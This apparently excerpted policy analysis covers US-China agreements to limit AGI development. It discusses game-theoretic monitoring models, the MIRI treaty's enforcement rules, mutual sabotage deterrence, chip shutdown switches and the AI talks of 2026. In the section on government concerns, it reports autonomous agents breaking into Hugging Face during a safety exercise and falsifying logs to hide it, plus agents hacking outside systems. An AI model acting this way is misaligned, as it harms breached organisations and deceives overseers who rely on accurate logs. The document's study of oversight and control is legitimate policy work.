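| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the window is shorter than 6.9 months. By month 24, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost each country 1.8, more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating. Inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections. The gap between their AI systems would look the same as on the first day, so neither government could tell from it that the agreement was about to fail.

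### What would make an agreement last longer?

Cooperation depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, both countries would keep cooperating through month 31.8. The pause in the example lasts 36 months, so a breakout begun after that point would not have time to succeed before the leader restarts anyway. The agreement could not begin if monitoring cost twice as much.

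Cooperation also fails sooner if a government is slow to restart its programme after learning of a breakout. It fails after month 14.8 instead of 18.9 if restarting takes one month, and after month 10.9 if it takes two. Compute that doubles every three months instead of every six has the same effect as the two-month delay.

Gan also suggests that both countries commit to the same amount of safety research during the pause and let inspectors check it. In a simulation, this lowers the chance of catastrophe after a 36-month pause by about 32%, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same cut to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more valuable, so a window of 5.4 months is enough and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

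More evenly matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. The two could never reach an agreement at the baseline price of monitoring, though they could at half that price. If the countries were also equal in capability, either could get ahead immediately, so the outcome would depend on how long a lead must be to be decisive. Cooperation would last until month 12.4 if the lead had to be 12 months, but would never start if six months were enough.

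Rivals might also change the payoffs instead of relying on monitoring. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the lagging country gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between the two countries.

### Could Plan A's five-year pause survive?

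Plan A's 60-month pause is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. Extending Gan's equations to the end of the fourth year gives a response window of about two months. Deterring a breakout would then take about six times as much monitoring as at the start, so each unit of monitoring would have to cost less than a third of what Gan assumes.

Plan A would make this harder because its extra compute would shrink the window and its published research would make the rivals more alike. In Gan's model, the follower takes 2.9 months longer to catch up if it learns from the leader at half the rate. Plan A would raise that rate, so the follower would catch up sooner.

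But Gan's model may be too pessimistic about Plan A in another respect. In the model, the window shrinks only because the secret programme keeps getting more compute. Under Plan A, a secret programme would mostly be limited to the chips it hid before the deal.

That leaves secret work inside declared data centres. If inspectors can account for all but 5% of the chips' work, that 5% amounts to more computing as the country adds chips. The governments could limit new chips during the pause, as Davidson's alternative to Plan A would, or keep improving the accounting. Gan likewise suggests a detection standard that gets stricter over time, or an earlier date for restarting development.

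### How much depends on the assumptions?

Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values given to survival and control, and calls the calibration illustrative. The dates are sensitive to these choices. If the leader would get 55% of the control in a race instead of 50%, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and cooperation fails after month 10.8. The main example also assumes that the leader's window to break out stays at 12 months. If that window shrinks too, cooperation may fail after month 12.4. Gan's example pauses AI when it can automate machine-learning engineering, an earlier stage than Plan A's top-expert level, so the dates do not transfer directly to Plan A.

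Cooperation can fail if governments assume a race is either too dangerous or not dangerous enough. The game puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 40%, but Gan's simulation of the full scenario puts it at 80%. If governments believed the higher figure, a country that discovered a breakout would do better to keep waiting than to join a race that would probably kill everyone. Its threat to restart would not be credible, so no amount of monitoring would deter its rival. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk would be low enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation would then last only until month 10.4. If a race carried a 28% risk, the threat would be credible from the first day, but countries would gain so little from avoiding a race that cooperation would fail almost immediately.

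So the agreement works best when a race is dangerous enough to be worth avoiding but not too dangerous to use as a punishment. Other penalties might avoid this problem, because a government could threaten them without risking a catastrophe.

The simulated benefits also depend on something like a pivotal act. For the main figures, Gan assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, for example by intervening defensively. A 24-month mutual pause then leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe. If the second country's development continues after the first finishes, the chance is 79%.

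Even when both of Gan's conditions hold, racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to advance does better by advancing too. Good monitoring makes cooperation possible, but each government also has to believe that the other intends to cooperate.

### Transparency and the record of past agreements

Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, but many governments would lose more from what inspectors learn. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers' competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. Their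 main results also hold when both sides can arm, as the United States and China can.

In Gan's game, cooperation on the first day of the pause is worth 1.64 after paying for monitoring, and racing is worth 1.0. Inspections could also harm a country's security, for example by showing a rival where to aim a cyberattack. If that harm were added to the game and exceeded 0.64, the country would refuse to sign. Methods that reveal little, such as "trusted clusters", could therefore matter as much as cheap sensors.

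Arms control is possible even between hostile states. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* draws on more than the US-Russian case to argue that states can reach agreements in tense times as well as calm ones. But it finds that these agreements need a careful balance between transparency and secrecy.

The United States and Russia signed New START, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons, in 2010. It was due to expire on 5 February 2021, but CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* reports that the two governments extended it without conditions for five years, to February 2026. Monitoring broke down before then. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

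The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted a much shorter time. It took effect in January 2016, and the United States withdrew in May 2018 under a new president who considered it a bad deal, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits.

New START's limits lasted long enough to cover Plan A's decade, while the Iran deal would have ended less than halfway through the five-year pause. A war over something else undermined New START, and an election ended the Iran deal. Neither broke down because inspectors caught someone secretly building a decisive weapon. The governments in Gan's game have fixed goals and no other disputes, so the game leaves out both kinds of failure. A real agreement could therefore fail long before the response window became too short.

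### The case for racing and the case against it

The strongest case for racing assumes that AGI is only a few years away and that whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. A treaty might last two years, but losing the race could put a country permanently under an authoritarian rival's control. If that rival is going to race anyway, restraint only makes it more likely to win. Racing would also bring AGI's medical and economic benefits sooner. It might not harm safety much, because alignment researchers need advanced models to study and could use them as assistants.

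Versions of this argument have had official support in the United States. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept most of these premises for the sake of argument and still conclude that racing is against a country's own interests. Their first reason is that the winner would also face an AI takeover, misuse of AGI, a preventive war by the losing side, a gradual breakdown of society, and a slow transfer of power to AI systems. Solving alignment would directly remove only the danger of a takeover. AI could also help a country find its rival's nuclear submarines and missiles, which might tempt it to strike first or make the rival more likely to launch on a false alarm.

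Racing also makes safety research less useful. Testing whether a model is dangerous does little good if nobody can risk stopping development when it is. If racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI has half as long to help with safety research before a better model replaces it.

They also doubt that winning the race would bring lasting control. A country might need to be many steps ahead of its rivals, who could steal its models or sabotage its data centres before it got that far ahead. An intelligence explosion might create a large enough lead, but it would also raise the risk that nobody stayed in control of the AI.

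They illustrate the argument with a series of payoff tables. The first represents the view of people who favour racing. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma like Gan's. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of the dangers, lower the value of racing alone to 3 because victory is uncertain, and raise the value of mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation brings benefits of its own. In the final table, a country does best to cooperate if its rival cooperates and to race if its rival races.

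Only the order of these numbers is meant seriously. Taken literally, they imply that a country should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. In Gan's game, a country would cheat even on a rival that was certain to comply, unless monitoring deterred it. The main disagreement is over how much a successful breakout is worth. Governments need strong monitoring if it would bring control of the world, but if it would mostly bring danger, they mainly need to convince each other of that.

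Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider that case unrealistic because a country that races gives its rival a reason to race too. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found in 2025 that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment showed that China was racing to build AGI. That is a fair reply to the claim that a race is inevitable, but China's behaviour in 2025 is weak evidence of what it would do if AGI were a year away.

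Even a government that is sure its rival will race doesn't have to race as fast as it can. In Gan's simulation, a leader that uses its lead for safety research, as in Plan C, can pause for up to 12 months before the follower overtakes it. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29% if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, but only from 99% to 94% if it can't. A 12-month pause also uses up the leader's entire lead, leaving it no time to respond if it misjudged the rival's progress.

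## What could be done about a country or company that breaks the rules?

In Gan's game, a country that catches its rival cheating can only restart its own AI programme. Real governments would have many other options, such as demanding to inspect a suspicious building or, at the extreme, bombing it.

| Response | Who decides | How fast it works | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | Under the MIRI treaty, the United States and China together | Within about a week of a complaint | The accused country vetoes it or moves the evidence |
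| Public finding | A treaty body, or any government with evidence | Days | Publishing the evidence exposes spies; the accused country denies it |
| Loss of chips and services | States that control chip production and cloud computing | Months or years, because existing chips keep working | Smuggling; domestic chip production |
| Restarting one's own development | Each government | Starts at once; takes months to matter | A race that nobody survives |
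| Disabling data centres remotely or on site | Whoever holds the switch | Minutes or hours, if the switch works | False alarms; hackers; owners who secretly disconnect the switch |
| Sabotage | Each government, in secret | Months of preparation | The rival repairs the damage or retaliates |
| Military force | Each government | Hours or days | War between nuclear powers |

Mild responses, such as complaints and inspections, are slow, and the fast ones could start a war. There is plenty of time for mild responses if a covert project needs years to catch up, but there may be very little if a government openly resumes training with all its chips.

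### How would the MIRI treaty enforce its rules?

Suppose American intelligence agencies suspect that China is hiding a data centre. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States would first complain to China, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation was unconvincing, the United States could ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. China would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval, and in the meantime foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year.

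But the council decides by consensus, so China, as a member, could veto an inspection of its own site, and apparently also a finding that it had broken the treaty. Baruch tried to remove this kind of veto in 1946. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council votes to stop it.

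But a veto would look suspicious, and the United States would not have to wait for the council. Any member with credible evidence that somebody is building superintelligence, or is about to, may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging the project with cyberattacks, seizing its chips, and destroying its hardware by military force. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as economic sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A country that attacks must publish its targets, reasons and conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but a council member could presumably veto any criticism of itself.

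The trigger for all this is very broad, because the treaty assumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A training run of 2×10^24 FLOP would count, although DeepSeek-R1 took twice as much compute in 2025 and caused no catastrophe. The response would have to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacking country would be the first to judge whether it was.

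States that refuse to join would face the same threat. Members would not normally sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and would need permission to sell them even the processors in modern phones. If that were not enough, members could stop them from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. States would have a good reason to join, because members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but would have trouble joining a treaty with China, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the rules, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

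Attacking a non-member would be hard to justify legally, since a treaty does not bind states that have not signed it. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training an AI model is not obviously one.

A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, surrender or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The other members may still attack it later if it tries to build superintelligence. It is hard to imagine either great power dismantling its AI industry in order to leave. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

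Scher and colleagues cite several cases of states using force against weapons programmes. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Iraq was bombed in 1998 after it failed to cooperate with inspectors, and Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran and Iraq were much weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons. These cases suggest that Washington and Beijing could jointly enforce a treaty on most other states, but they provide little evidence about how either could enforce it on the other.

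### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Governments might also deter each other without any treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the company Scale AI, proposed this in March 2025. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

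1. A state that builds superintelligence first could dominate its rivals, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.
2. Rivals therefore cannot afford to let it finish.
3. AI projects are easier to attack than to defend, because they depend on large, expensive and exposed data centres.
4. Each state expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, so none makes one.

The attacks could begin with quietly corrupting a training run and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this position. They want governments to make it more stable by preparing for sabotage and telling each other in advance how they would respond to particular actions. AI development could then continue only on terms that the rivals would tolerate.

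In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz calls the proposal "highly not crazy" if its assumptions hold, but there are several. One is that states can recognise when to act. A critic of the AI Futures Project raises a problem with Plan A that also applies to MAIM. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other would see it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a panel of experts, who notoriously disagree, concluding that a dangerous intelligence explosion may have begun. A rival might attack over a harmless training run, or wait too long because the decisive advance was an algorithm, which satellites can't photograph.

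The threat also deters leaders only if they believe it. According to *Against racing to AGI*, this makes MAIM dangerous, because somebody important may not have understood the threat. The paper also predicts that the deterrence will be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will make AI projects harder to stop.

Sabotage might not achieve much either. Most AI chips are in a few dozen large data centres, but simulated strikes suggest that destroying even 90% of a country's chips would delay it only briefly, because so many new ones arrive each year. Attacking chip factories as well would cause a longer delay, especially if done early, but there would then be less evidence to justify an attack. No simulated strike in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years. The victim could also recover much of the lost time by giving its surviving chips to its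 best laboratory. Moving chips underground or spreading them over more sites would make attacks harder. China is also far less able to strike the United States than the United States is to strike China.

The gravest danger is nuclear war. Dozens of strikes on a nuclear power's territory could look like the start of a larger attack, and a leader who expected to lose control of the future might take enormous risks to prevent that. But *Against racing to AGI* argues that a race would also raise the risk of escalation, so this danger alone doesn't show that racing is better.

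MAIM might make AI less safe. If the standoff lasted for years, each state would want AIs that strongly favoured its own side and policed its rivals. Training AIs to behave this way might make them more likely to seek power, and so harder to control.

### Plan A's shutdown switches

In 2026 the debate moved on to whether rivals could agree in advance to make themselves easy to sabotage. Plan A includes such a scheme, called mutually assured compute destruction. After Hendrycks complained that *AI 2040* had not credited MAIM, one of its authors promised to add a citation.

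Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that under the scheme, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and the chips would run only while they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada and depend on American messages in the same way. If one country caught the other cheating, it would stop the messages and destroy the other's data centres. Bombing a data centre in Mongolia would still be very serious, but it would not be an attack on American soil. Scher and colleagues mention similar off-switches and foreign sites as options but leave them out of their draft.

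The destruction is supposed to make progress reversible by removing the chips that accumulate under the agreement. Forethought calculates how much those chips would speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve their successors. In its calculation, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an explosion about five times as fast, so one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. These figures extend a rough rule over a 10,000-fold increase in compute and could be far off, but even 15 days would leave little time for diplomacy.

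Forethought doubts that the victim could react quickly enough. A cheat might use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment, and could copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before anyone noticed. It might also disable the switches secretly and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Forethought suggests keeping American forces well away from Mongolia and building AIs that refuse to help anyone defeat the inspections.

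The hardest part would be getting the victim to carry out its threat to destroy the cheat's data centres. Fear of retaliation prevents nuclear attacks, but under Plan A it would discourage the victim from punishing the cheat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centres, the United States would destroy China's. To prevent quick rebuilding, both would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. The two countries would be left with the older chips that each keeps in storage, out of its rival's reach, in the proportions that existed before the deal. The American advantage in compute would grow from about 2 to 1 to about 10 to 1.

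The critic of the AI Futures Project worries instead that somebody might use the switch too readily. China might decide that it could do without AI chips more easily than the United States, and destroy both countries' data centres to gain an economic advantage. The United States could not be sure whether China would gain or lose by doing this, because it would not know whether China's leaders care more about the AI race or the rest of the economy. An unstable American president might also trigger the scheme for no good reason.

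Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would remove the victim's hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy most of two economies before anybody checked it. Enforcement would be harder with more countries involved. If European companies caught up, for example, China might be able to reach some of their data centres that the United States could not, so the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

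Forethought's other suggestion is to limit chips at first and let software improve slowly. This seems better, despite the risk that covert projects would copy the software, because there would be much less to destroy if the deal failed. Governments could add chips later if that turned out to be safer. Removing chips later would mean demolishing valuable data centres and factories, which their owners would resist.

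### How would the two governments settle a dispute?

The critic's main complaint is that Plan A describes in detail how the two countries could destroy each other's chips, but barely describes how they would settle a disagreement before that point. In one episode in the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way to make AIs that keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because a safety test means less if the model can pick up new abilities afterwards. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban that also covers American companies.

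One critic argues that an agreement with no procedure for handling violations is not much of a deal. International agreements usually narrow what the parties can bargain over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute rules are supposed to do. "Is the plan to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis?" the critic asks. Agreeing on a procedure may be hard, because China and the United States would each probably reject any that suited the other, and neither would want a third country to cast the deciding vote.

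One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one. The author added that research transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose. The critic answered that governments might never sign on those terms, because a leader in Beijing or Washington would be trading a vague risk from AI for the definite risk that a rival could cripple the economy at will.

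A loose agreement would probably be better than none, but that doesn't help if its looseness stops governments from joining. A default rule might fill part of the gap. Under the MIRI treaty, a training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so the run doesn't start if they disagree. The Chinese company would have had to wait until both governments were satisfied, and nobody would have needed a tiebreaker or a threat. Either government could abuse its veto to hold back the other's companies, but an unfair delay is much easier to reverse than the bombing of a data centre.

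### What can governments do about their own companies?

A company is easier to restrain than a great power, because its government can use courts and police without risking a war. Licensing is the most useful tool, since it works before any harm occurs. A government could require a licence for large training runs and withdraw it from a company that hides a run. Under the MIRI treaty, inspectors could also pause a run that shows worrying capabilities.

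Governments can reinforce licences by controlling chip sales. Astral Codex Ten explains that under Plan A, the US and China would tell chip companies to supply only licensed customers and would send auditors to check. American export controls already do something similar for foreign buyers. Cutting off new chips would not stop a company from using the ones it has, so regulators might also want a way to turn those off. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes an earlier proposal to build such a switch into the hardware.

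Liability, which lets injured people sue, is less suitable for extreme risks. It can make companies more careful about ordinary accidents, but the damage from a catastrophe could exceed what a company can pay, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Compulsory insurance would help only with a company's inability to pay.

Countries can prosecute individuals who do banned research. Scher and colleagues want each country to make the punishment severe enough to deter them, and they suggest that deliberately trying to build superintelligence could become a crime against humanity. They think most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so governments could start by restricting funding and publication. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work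 so that they would not sell their skills.

The US government already has some of the necessary powers. Besides the Defense Production Act, it has export rules that can require a licence before a company shares controlled technology with a foreign employee. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid inventors to publish or use their inventions. Under the Atomic Energy Act, certain nuclear information is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even in a private company. Courts have not settled whether this last rule violates the constitutional right to free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. Congress wrote none of these laws to stop a company from training a dangerous AI, so a lasting ban would probably need a new law.

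China's government can usually act faster. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules, which include security reviews for services that could influence public opinion. Those rules exempt research that companies do not offer to the public, and a dangerous model would first appear in such research. The government could presumably stop it anyway, but foreigners would find it hard to tell whether it had done so.

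Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A assumes the United States can suddenly command its industry as China does, and that China becomes as open to auditors as the United States. Independent evaluators could supply technical knowledge that regulators lack, but not legal authority or the capacity to enforce a decision. Companies may also use their influence to weaken the rules. Forethought notes that NVIDIA successfully lobbied Washington to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against destroying data centres.

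The other country would also need to know whether it was dealing with a rogue company or a cheating government. The MIRI treaty offers a partial test, because a government that discovers an illegal training run on its territory must report and stop it. Its rival has little reason to retaliate if it does so promptly, but if a foreign intelligence service finds the run first, the government will have trouble proving that it did not know.

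## How close are Washington and Beijing to such an agreement?

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the Americans, they had also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. They had not announced any limits on the AI that either country may build.

Joint control of AGI development would also require, at a minimum, that both countries believe the danger is real, agree on who keeps the technological lead, control their own laboratories, have working channels of communication, and get help from the other countries that make advanced chips.

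### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University. That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must always control nuclear weapons. Little more happened until May 2026, when Donald Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi to launch a government dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a "protocol", mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists.

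The first round took place in September, shortly before Xi visited Washington. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who also run the trade talks, led it. China's commerce ministry said the round was part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi's visit ended on 25 September, and the White House published the results late that night. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists a dialogue on risks and benefits, which would meet again by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. China's foreign ministry announced the same two measures the next day. But the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the ministry said only that it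 "respects the US side's wording".

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI. He expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

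Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement. This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this commitment. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. The article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole.

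| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology (September) | Both sides will say "super intelligence" | China respects the American wording |
| Dialogue (September) | Risks and benefits; next meeting by November | Risks and benefits; next meeting in November |
| Incidents (September) | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Military AI (November) | Humans take part in all major military decisions | AI stays under human control; no specific military limits |
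| Shared rules (November) | Trump announces "joint guardrails" | Both sides will cooperate more on AI |

It is unclear whether the meeting due by November took place, or what officials agreed if it did. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article about what the two sides should discuss next, still described the next round as due that month. The Taiwanese news site UDN, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as 27 November.

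### Do both governments think the danger is real?

Washington and Beijing had good reasons to worry in the summer of 2026. Nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. Anthropic also disclosed that its internal models had hacked outside organisations.

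More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies then signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, notes that the letter did not explain how to pace development. Anthropic said separately that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace. A government can propose limits much more easily when the companies it would restrain are asking for them.

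Trump's statements about AI guardrails have been mixed. In September he was reluctant to add them because he wanted to preserve the American lead, although his officials were already discussing them with China. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" and rejected any "globalist regulation" that would stifle it. Back in Washington on 20 November, he said that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up joint guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for him. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

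Xi has been more consistent. When he launched the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, he called for AI to remain "always under human control". The Center for American Progress thinks his government also has a selfish reason to care, because a rogue AI that caused chaos in China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. It suspects that Beijing fears Chinese laboratories less than an American one rushing out a model under pressure from investors. That is an outsider's guess, but it would explain why China wants to know what American companies are doing.

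Most of these concerns are about hackers, terrorists and accidents. Xiao Qian, one of the Tsinghua authors, focuses mostly on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and worries that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Chinese experts also use "loss of control" in several senses. A hotline and better testing are sensible responses to accidents and misuse. But a government would probably accept a halt to training only if it believed that the next few generations of AI might permanently escape human control, and neither government has said it believes this.

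Friedman doubts that even this belief would be enough. He says *AI 2040* predicts that Chinese leaders will support an agreement once they grasp what superintelligence could do. But they might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in an international consortium that restrained their military and inspected their research.

### Is China racing to build AGI?

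On 8 September, Bessent rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The 2024 proposal for an American Manhattan Project to build AGI also assumed that the US was competing with China. But several specialists doubt that China is trying to build AGI first.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. The government's priority was to spread AI through the economy, partly to reduce the country's dependence on cheap exports. It planned to supply companies with more computing power and data, but showed no sign of funding a Manhattan Project for AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued that the real race was between American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

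The more recent Tsinghua collection, published in June 2026, mostly agrees. In it, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University says China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. He says the US concentrates resources on ever more capable models, while China builds computing networks and uses AI in factories and public services. But he also calls AGI a strategic asset and thinks China is building the abilities it would need to develop it. Another contributor, Qi Haotian, says neither country is willing to look weak in military AI, and that they could "win the race but lose security".

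China's approach to chips is also ambiguous. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the best NVIDIA chips they can buy under licence, because China is building its own chip industry. A government that wanted AGI as fast as possible would presumably want those chips now. But The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. Chinese companies clearly want more compute than they can get at home, whatever they plan to do with it.

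So China seems to be following the leaders closely without having made AGI a national goal. That weakens Bessent's claim, since a country that is not racing may be willing to accept a limit on it. China would also give up less if it could keep using existing models, as it could under the MIRI treaty, because it says it cares most about using them. But American negotiators might conclude from this that the United States would be giving up far more than China. China's priorities could also change quickly if American companies came close to AGI.

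### Who would keep the technological lead?

Friedman thinks Plan A solves the wrong problem. Inspections can show whether a country is keeping an agreement, but they do not give it a reason to want one. Both governments may fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who gets the best research, who sets the limits, who inspects military sites and who gains most when the slowdown ends.

There may be no terms that both Washington and Beijing would accept. Plan A would attract China by giving it access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, and Friedman expects Washington to reject the plan for those reasons. If the agreement instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it and its inspections as an attempt to contain China.

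Both countries can gain from an agreement that makes catastrophe less likely. Suppose that control over advanced AI is worth 100 points in total, and that a catastrophe leaves everyone with nothing. Suppose also that both governments think a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe and would otherwise give the United States 70 points and China 30. Racing is then worth an average of 56 points to the United States and 24 to China. An agreement that cuts the risk to 5% raises the average total from 80 points to 95, so both countries do better than racing under any deal that gives the United States an average of between 56 and 71 points and China the rest.

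Now suppose the Americans think a race is no more dangerous than the agreement and would give them 90 points. They will want at least 85.5, while China still wants 24. Together they want 109.5 points, but only 95 are available. These numbers are invented, but they show that Friedman's objection is strongest when governments disagree about the danger or when each is too confident of winning. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, sees something like this today. He told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

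Even a fair division might not last. Under Plan A, China would steadily catch up, so a future American president would inherit a worse deal than the one an earlier president signed. In principle the United States could ask for compensation at the start, but it would have to trust China to keep providing it once China was stronger. Friedman is right that monitoring equipment can't solve this problem of trust.

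The two governments are not negotiating over the lead. Trump says he wants to sell China only "older chips" and would be happy to sell it none. On 16 November, three days before he met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened controls on chip exports and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips in other countries. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so Bessent was helping to restrict China's access to compute while also in charge of talking to China about AI risks.

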